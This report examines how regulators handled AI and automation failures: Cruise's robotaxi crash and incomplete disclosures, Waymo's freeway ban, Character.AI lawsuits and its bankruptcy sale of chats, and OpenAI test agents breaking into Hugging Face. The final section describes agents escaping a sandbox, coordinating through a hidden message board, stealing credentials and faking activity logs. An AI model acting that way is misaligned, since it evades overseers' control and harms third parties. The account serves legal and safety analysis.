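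In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also produce records from its internal AI review board and from government investigations into its use of AI for these claims. It does not have to hand over the program's source code or the data and rules behind it, so the families' experts may be unable to test the program themselves. Elkins left the central dispute, whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage, for a later stage.

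The court has not yet decided whether the families can represent other members in a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until September 14, 2026, to submit expert statements on that question. In August the two sides were also arguing over part of the premiums that members paid, which the families want to recover, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth sought to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. The families objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defense too late.

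## The Cruise robotaxi crash: regulators who compared accounts

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. It belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). Regulators supervised robotaxis much more closely than Epic's sepsis model, whose weaknesses university researchers had found. Cruise needed permits from two California agencies and had to report crashes to a federal one. In its first briefings, it did not tell any of the three that its car had dragged the woman, and they learned about it partly from other agencies.

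### What the software misjudged

The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk at Fifth and Market streets against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and fled. Police judged that driver most at fault. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the robotaxi's data to reconstruct the crash in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission.

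| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph, having just begun to brake |
| 1.8 after | The robotaxi stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
| 5.8 after | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The robotaxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

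Exponent thought the robotaxi may have been unable to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably would have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed put to investigate.

The robotaxi moved again because its software misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. The software located impacts using its latest tracking data on nearby objects. Just before the collision, the laser sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision.

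The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them as part of a person. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. Exponent depended on data from Cruise, its client, but its findings on the second movement were unfavorable to the company.

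### Three regulators with different powers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and oversee recalls, but it does not license driverless services. In June 2021 it issued a standing order that required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Under the version in force in 2023, as set out in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a company had to report within one day, update the report on the tenth day, and send any important new information by the middle of the following month. NHTSA asked for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form.

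California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits to test driverless cars and to run them commercially, and it can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) had approved an expansion of Cruise's driverless service less than two months before the crash. A company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its authority to carry passengers without a driver.

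The DMV had a collision form with space for a written description, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. The robotaxi was operating under a commercial permit, so Cruise sent the DMV only an insurance form. Under that reading, a car the DMV had approved for commercial use had a lighter reporting duty than one still being tested. The utilities commission required copies of whatever reports the DMV's rules required, so both state agencies had to rely on what Cruise chose to tell them or on asking the right questions.

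### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise published the firm's findings with Exponent's review. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer posted an internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees knew before the day's briefings began. In a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". The staff nevertheless decided to play a 45-second video from the car's nine camera views and wait for questions, without pointing out the dragging.

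| Agency | What it heard on October 3 | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call at 10:30 a.m.; the footage failed before the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| DMV | A meeting at 11:30 a.m.; the two sides disagree about which footage Cruise showed | October 13 |
| Utilities commission | A phone call at about 12:30 p.m. that left out the dragging | October 19 |
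| City police, fire and transportation agencies | A video call at 3:30 p.m.; Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked | During the call |

The city agencies had no power over Cruise's permits, but they got the fullest account. A fire official noticed the car start moving again and asked for a replay, and Cruise played the video as many as six times. Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, then told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman, and Forbes published the story on October 6. Cruise had been telling journalists that the car stopped immediately, and it chose not to correct this when the reporter asked.

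The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that it learned of the second movement only in a discussion with another government agency, which it did not name. On October 10 it asked Cruise for the full video. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission's staff met the DMV the next day and learned that the DMV was seeking longer footage. Cruise first showed the DMV a different edit, without the front views that showed the dragging most clearly. An official asked where the nine-camera version was, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

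NHTSA's staff saw the dragging in their copy of the video. But the written report that Cruise filed an hour after sending the video left out everything after the collision. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. Cruise stated in its ten-day report that there was nothing new. It did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until November 3, after GM pressed it to do so.

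Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is disputed. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that it did, and blamed poor leadership and a fixation on press reports that wrongly held the robotaxi responsible for the first impact. But the firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also noted that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which is evidence against an intent to hide the dragging. However, it later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion.

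### Which penalties were for the crash

| Date | Consequence | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, which also ends its driverless passenger service | The car's behavior and the omission |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise files a recall covering 950 driving systems | The car's behavior |
| June 20, 2024 | The utilities commission approves a $112,500 settlement | Incomplete reporting |
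| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete reporting |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | A false report |

The three fines total $2,112,500, and all were for what Cruise failed to report. No agency fined the company for running the woman over or dragging her. Cruise paid her $8 million in a private settlement, according to SFist (2024), almost four times the total of the fines.

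The utilities commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information, the most the commission could charge (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The penalty depended on the length of the delay, not on how badly the woman was hurt. The commission was partly responsible for that delay because it had given Cruise two weeks to answer its written request for the video. It rejected calls for an independent investigation.

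NHTSA's consent order, which runs for two years with a possible third, required Cruise to correct four older crash reports and to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise paid the fine, ran a compliance program and met its other obligations for three years.

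The permit suspension almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the fines did. It applied only in California, but within days Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

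### Whether the overlap helped

The overlap between agencies helped because Cruise's briefings went wrong in different ways. The footage played properly for the city but not for NHTSA, so some officials knew what others had missed. If the DMV had been the only agency involved, it might have taken much longer to realize it had more to ask.

The agencies could also act on what they learned. The car had recorded the crash, so they did not have to choose between witnesses' memories. The federal reporting order let NHTSA penalize the omission without first proving that the car was defective. (Some states now also impose reporting duties on developers of advanced AI models.) The DMV could suspend the driverless cars without going to court, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed the suspension.

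But this took three weeks. NHTSA had the full video and city officials had discussed the dragging on October 3, but Cruise's driverless cars kept carrying passengers until October 24. Cruise's managers had considered grounding the fleet the day after the crash and decided against it. The agency with the clearest power to stop the cars did not have the best evidence, and as far as the public record shows, it got its first warning through an informal conversation. A single regulator with both the video and the permit power might have acted sooner, so the overlap partly made up for a problem that the division of powers had helped create.

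In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the federal reporting rule, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. On that schedule, Cruise could have filed its first report after the Forbes story.

### California's freeway restriction on Waymo

The DMV used its permit power more narrowly against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but not from other roads. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and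 that its cars hit nothing.

The restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. This time the DMV acted before a serious injury. It also relied less on the company's account, since one incident happened in front of police officers and a motorist filmed it.

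California cannot restrict Waymo in other states, but the company paused freeway driving there too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo could resume freeway driving outside California without the DMV's approval.

Federal recalls apply nationwide. For a robotaxi, a recall often means a software update, as when Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed stopped school buses. A company can announce a recall before it has a fix ready. It must then repair the defect, but unlike a permit suspension, the recall does not by itself take the cars off the road in the meantime.

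## Companion chatbots: between consumer product and medical device

California could take Cruise's and Waymo's cars off its roads because both companies needed its permits. A company needs no permit to offer chatbots that act as friends, romantic partners or confidants, even if many of its users are teenagers. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, faced lawsuits for two years over the deaths of minors before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy judge must now decide what happens to its users' conversations.

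### What the families alleged

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In October 2026 the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026).

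Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbot had manipulated him emotionally, drawn him into a sexual relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. She also claimed she would have kept him off the app if the company had warned her of its dangers.

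Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023. According to Smalley, at least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health harm by October 2026. Garcia's case never reached a trial on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

### Why no agency clearly had charge

The FDA decides whether a product is a medical device by its intended use, and Character.AI called its service entertainment. Some of its characters had labels such as "Therapist" and claimed expertise in particular treatments, but users could create characters themselves, so the FDA would have struggled to show that the company intended to treat anyone.

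The FTC had a better argument. Jones reports that when two consumer groups tested the service, a therapist character promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". The company used conversations to train its models, so the FTC could call such a promise deceptive. It could also argue that the service was unfair to teenagers. The company could answer that it told users the characters were fictional.

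Unlike Section 5, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 allows fines for a first violation. It requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if they aim a service at children or know the child's age. It does not regulate what a chatbot may tell a child, and it did not cover Sewell, who was already 14.

Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous reply to three people who have told it they are in despair.

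| User and product | Main federal safeguard before any harm occurs |
|---|---|
| An adult using an app sold to treat depression | FDA oversight of the app as a medical device |
| A 12-year-old using an app sold as entertainment | A parent's consent to data collection, if the 1998 law applies |
| A 14-year-old using the same entertainment app | None specific to chatbots or teenagers |

The FTC could bring a Section 5 case after any of the three, but it has no duty to do so.

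### What the FTC and FDA did in 2025

On September 11, 2025, about 18 months after Sewell's death, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion bots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

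The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' attention, how they approve characters and what they do with personal information from conversations. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders required the companies to answer but not to change their products.

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though no regulator had ordered it to. The company was facing lawsuits, questions from the FTC and bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

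An FDA advisory committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Its chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

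The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The FDA then asked about riskier versions, such as one sold without a prescription to people who felt sad but had no diagnosis. Members worried that patients might form "unhealthy parasocial relationships", or one-sided attachments, with a chatbot. For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted large trials, continuous supervision by clinicians and strict limits on use.

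These were recommendations, and they concerned only products intended as treatment. A company that sold a chatbot to treat teenage depression could therefore face years of clinical trials, while a company that marketed a similar chatbot as entertainment would face none, even if teenagers used both for the same purpose.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether the FDA should close this gap. Sneha Dave, who runs an organization for young patients, wanted the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued that such products can be low-risk under existing guidance and help people who cannot get care. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that someone with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. Her argument seems stronger than Hull's for a service like Character.AI, where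 a conversation can move from a game to suicidal thoughts.

FDA authorization could also make it harder for families to sue. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies might use it to defend themselves against claims by injured consumers. His concern had some basis, since the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety.

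### State investigations and new laws

State attorneys general went further than the federal agencies. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, who had settled with Pieces Technologies over its accuracy claims, opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to Jones, the state's attorney general alleged that the company had collected data from children under 13 without valid parental consent and used their personal disclosures to improve its model.

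Legislatures also began to write rules for chatbots. Illinois was one of the states that had acted before the FDA's meeting (Covington, 2025). Its August 2025 law prohibits companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law is aimed at products offered as therapy, so a company could try to avoid it, as it could the FDA's rules, by calling its chatbot entertainment.

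California's law, in force since January 2026, leaves less room for this. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever the company calls them. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required similar crisis procedures and reminders since November 2025, and its attorney general enforces them. Chatbot safety laws in more states take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

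### The Florida ruling on speech and product liability

Garcia's lawsuit relied on older law. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. Like the Zelle ruling in New York, her ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, would support a case.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared its characters to those in video games, whose dialogue courts treat as speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left her free to decide otherwise later in the case.

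In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the judge's reasoning plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech means. He thought the real question was who was speaking. He is probably right that the output is speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not have ended the case. The First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising, for example, and Garcia also objected to how the company had built the app.

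That distinction was central to the ruling on product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would be a design defect. The most disturbing part of the case was the hardest to fit into product liability, because a message that encouraged a boy's despair looks more like expression.

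Goldman thinks the line is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Some features are indeed hard to classify, such as a character that insists it is a real person. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, which weakens his argument, at least for sexual content.

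Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google. Garcia alleged that Google engineers had first built the underlying model at the company, and that Google had helped integrate its models into the app and supplied cloud computing. If true, this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Goldman worried that any developer could then be liable for whatever other companies build with its model. No court considered this question after the fake Biden robocall, because the voters did not sue ElevenLabs.

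Garcia could also pursue a claim under Florida's consumer protection law, based partly on the characters that posed as therapists. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

### What the settlements left undecided

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October. The families avoided years of litigation with an uncertain result, but the settlements meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

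No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling either. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The
 case then settled before a final judgment. Other judges can cite her reasoning on speech, design defects and Google's role, but they do not have to follow it, so a family that sues another chatbot company will have to argue these points again.

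### How a bankruptcy court came to decide about users' chats

According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It asked to sell its assets, which included its users' conversations, free of earlier claims.

Congress gave bankruptcy courts a role in protecting such data in 2005. Five years earlier, the FTC had sued Toysmart, a failed online toy store, for trying to sell customer information it had promised never to share. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, a sale of that information must either be consistent with the policy or win the court's approval. An independent ombudsman advises the judge, who must consider the circumstances and whether the sale would break other laws. The protection therefore depends heavily on the wording of the company's own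 policy.

Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, when it was already trying to sell its assets. The office also quoted a chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing without explicit permission. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed one on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction.

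The attorneys general had filed their first notice two days after the bankruptcy. A draft sale contract then left out all nine conditions they had set, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). On November 14 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the previous day, as opening bidder for the app and its user data at $10 million. Shannon accepted this bidder on condition that the company identify the bidder's backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

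Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 20 to the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats. The sale would have covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The buyer would not have had to honor users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. An analyst whom Smalley interviewed thought the existing privacy policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to change it. But many users might agree without realizing how much their chats reveal.

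Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the service running and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer.

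The attorneys general probably deserve some credit for that exclusion, which addresses one of their main objections. The sale still includes about 19 million US accounts, and if the company relies on registered ages, it will miss children who claimed to be adults. The buyer will also get the AI models. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In a 2022 case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data from children under 13.

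Shannon could attach further conditions. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the winning bidders agreed to new limits on their use of customers' DNA data. The hearing on the Character.AI sale is set for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31. If Shannon approves the sale free of earlier claims, families who sue later over past conversations will probably have to seek compensation from what remains of the bankrupt company or from other defendants, such as Google.

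## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: what happened and who had to be told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face, and then OpenAI, announced it, whereas regulators learned of the deaths linked to Character.AI largely through families and their lawyers. Probably no law required OpenAI to report the break-in to a government.

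### From the first warning signs to the disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It ran a test called ExploitGym in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The models escaped through a software flaw, then used leaked login details and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find answers to the test. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

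OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission; used leaked Hugging Face logins | An OpenAI team saw some unauthorized internet access around this time |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff let the test continue |
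| July 5 | Had taken over an internal software server | OpenAI took the server offline |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16 |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert; OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | – | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |

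OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21.

During training runs in May, agents that could not reach the files they needed began leaving notes for one another on the internal server. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents also hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site itself that month. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity to the July break-in.

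The later warnings were more obvious. On June 27, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, they discovered that agents had administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and resumed cyber testing on July 7. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

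According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The company also said its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some employees had been worried for months. Two of them warned top executives about security, but the executives ignored them, according to a New York Times report included in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*.

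### How much the agents took

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

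The break-in injured nobody, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. An employee who worked on the investigation told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

The agents did take private data, including a large file of test material from one user's account. An OpenAI representative told California legislators that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). That statement is consistent with access to a few customers' data, which the technical report confirms.

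The agents also used accounts on four other online services and broke into software that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's platform. OpenAI was a victim too. On July 19, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from its systems, including some that belonged to the tool that had raised the alarm earlier that day.

### Whether OpenAI noticed unaided

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

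Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its role. OpenAI wrote in its July 21 statement that its security team had found the activity "internally". Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not realize its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement, according to Aaj TV's *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*. Another version circulated online, that OpenAI learned of the break-in when the FBI called on July 18 or 19.

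The first two accounts are compatible. The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI did not yet link to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had used them. Willison, who built a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, also says OpenAI found out during this exchange.

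The evidence that a call from the FBI tipped off OpenAI is weak. The story may have begun with Reuters' finding, carried by CTech, that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. Reuters could not establish what prompted OpenAI to check its logs that weekend, so a tip is possible, but OpenAI mentions none in its account of the detection. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* reports that the FBI declined to say whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. OpenAI probably noticed its agents' misbehavior without help, six days after the break-in ended, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn where the agents had been.

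An outside review could not resolve this. OpenAI gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to study the agents' behavior, but they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or responded. Mission Local reports that they studied the period from June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a start date of July 7. Either way, the period began after the May warnings and ended before the July 19 alert.

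### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, so it was in force during the break-in. Under that law, a developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

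*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) states that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically. The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the definition's four categories. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its "weights" are the numbers, produced by training, that determine its output.

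| Category | Did it happen here? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody died or was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

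A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

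### Applying the fourth category

The law applies only if a frontier model was involved. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show that either model crossed the computing threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

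If the models did pass the threshold, the next element is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. Mission Local reports that METR's review has since found that agents faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception.

The deception must also have been used to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents clearly got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deceptive. Faking an activity log fits the wording better, because the developer relies on such logs to see what its agents have done.

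The sharpest disagreement is about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute's text does not support this, because it excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether models could find and exploit software flaws in assigned targets. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this element arguably met, and theirs is the better reading. The exception would cover a test designed to elicit such deception, but not everything a model does during a hacking test.

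OpenAI could answer that it had asked the models to attack computer systems by complex routes, so an escape was an extreme form of what it wanted to measure. That argument is weaker for the attack on an uninvolved company. It fails for the agents' first attempts to get around the controls, which happened in May during training on ordinary tasks.

Arnold and Llerena think that the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in did little financial damage and did not come close to killing 50 people. But the statute lists both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. This category requires only a demonstrated increase in risk, not an actual catastrophe. A reasonable official could decide either way, so Arnold and Llerena are right that coverage is unclear.

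California officials decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

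The definition makes it hard for even a willing developer to know whether it must report, because it first has to work out whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk had grown. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to help answer such questions. The federal crash-reporting order that applied to Cruise required no such judgments.

### When a report would have been due

The 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so the deadline would depend on which discovery counted.

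| Discovery | Report due in California |
|---|---|
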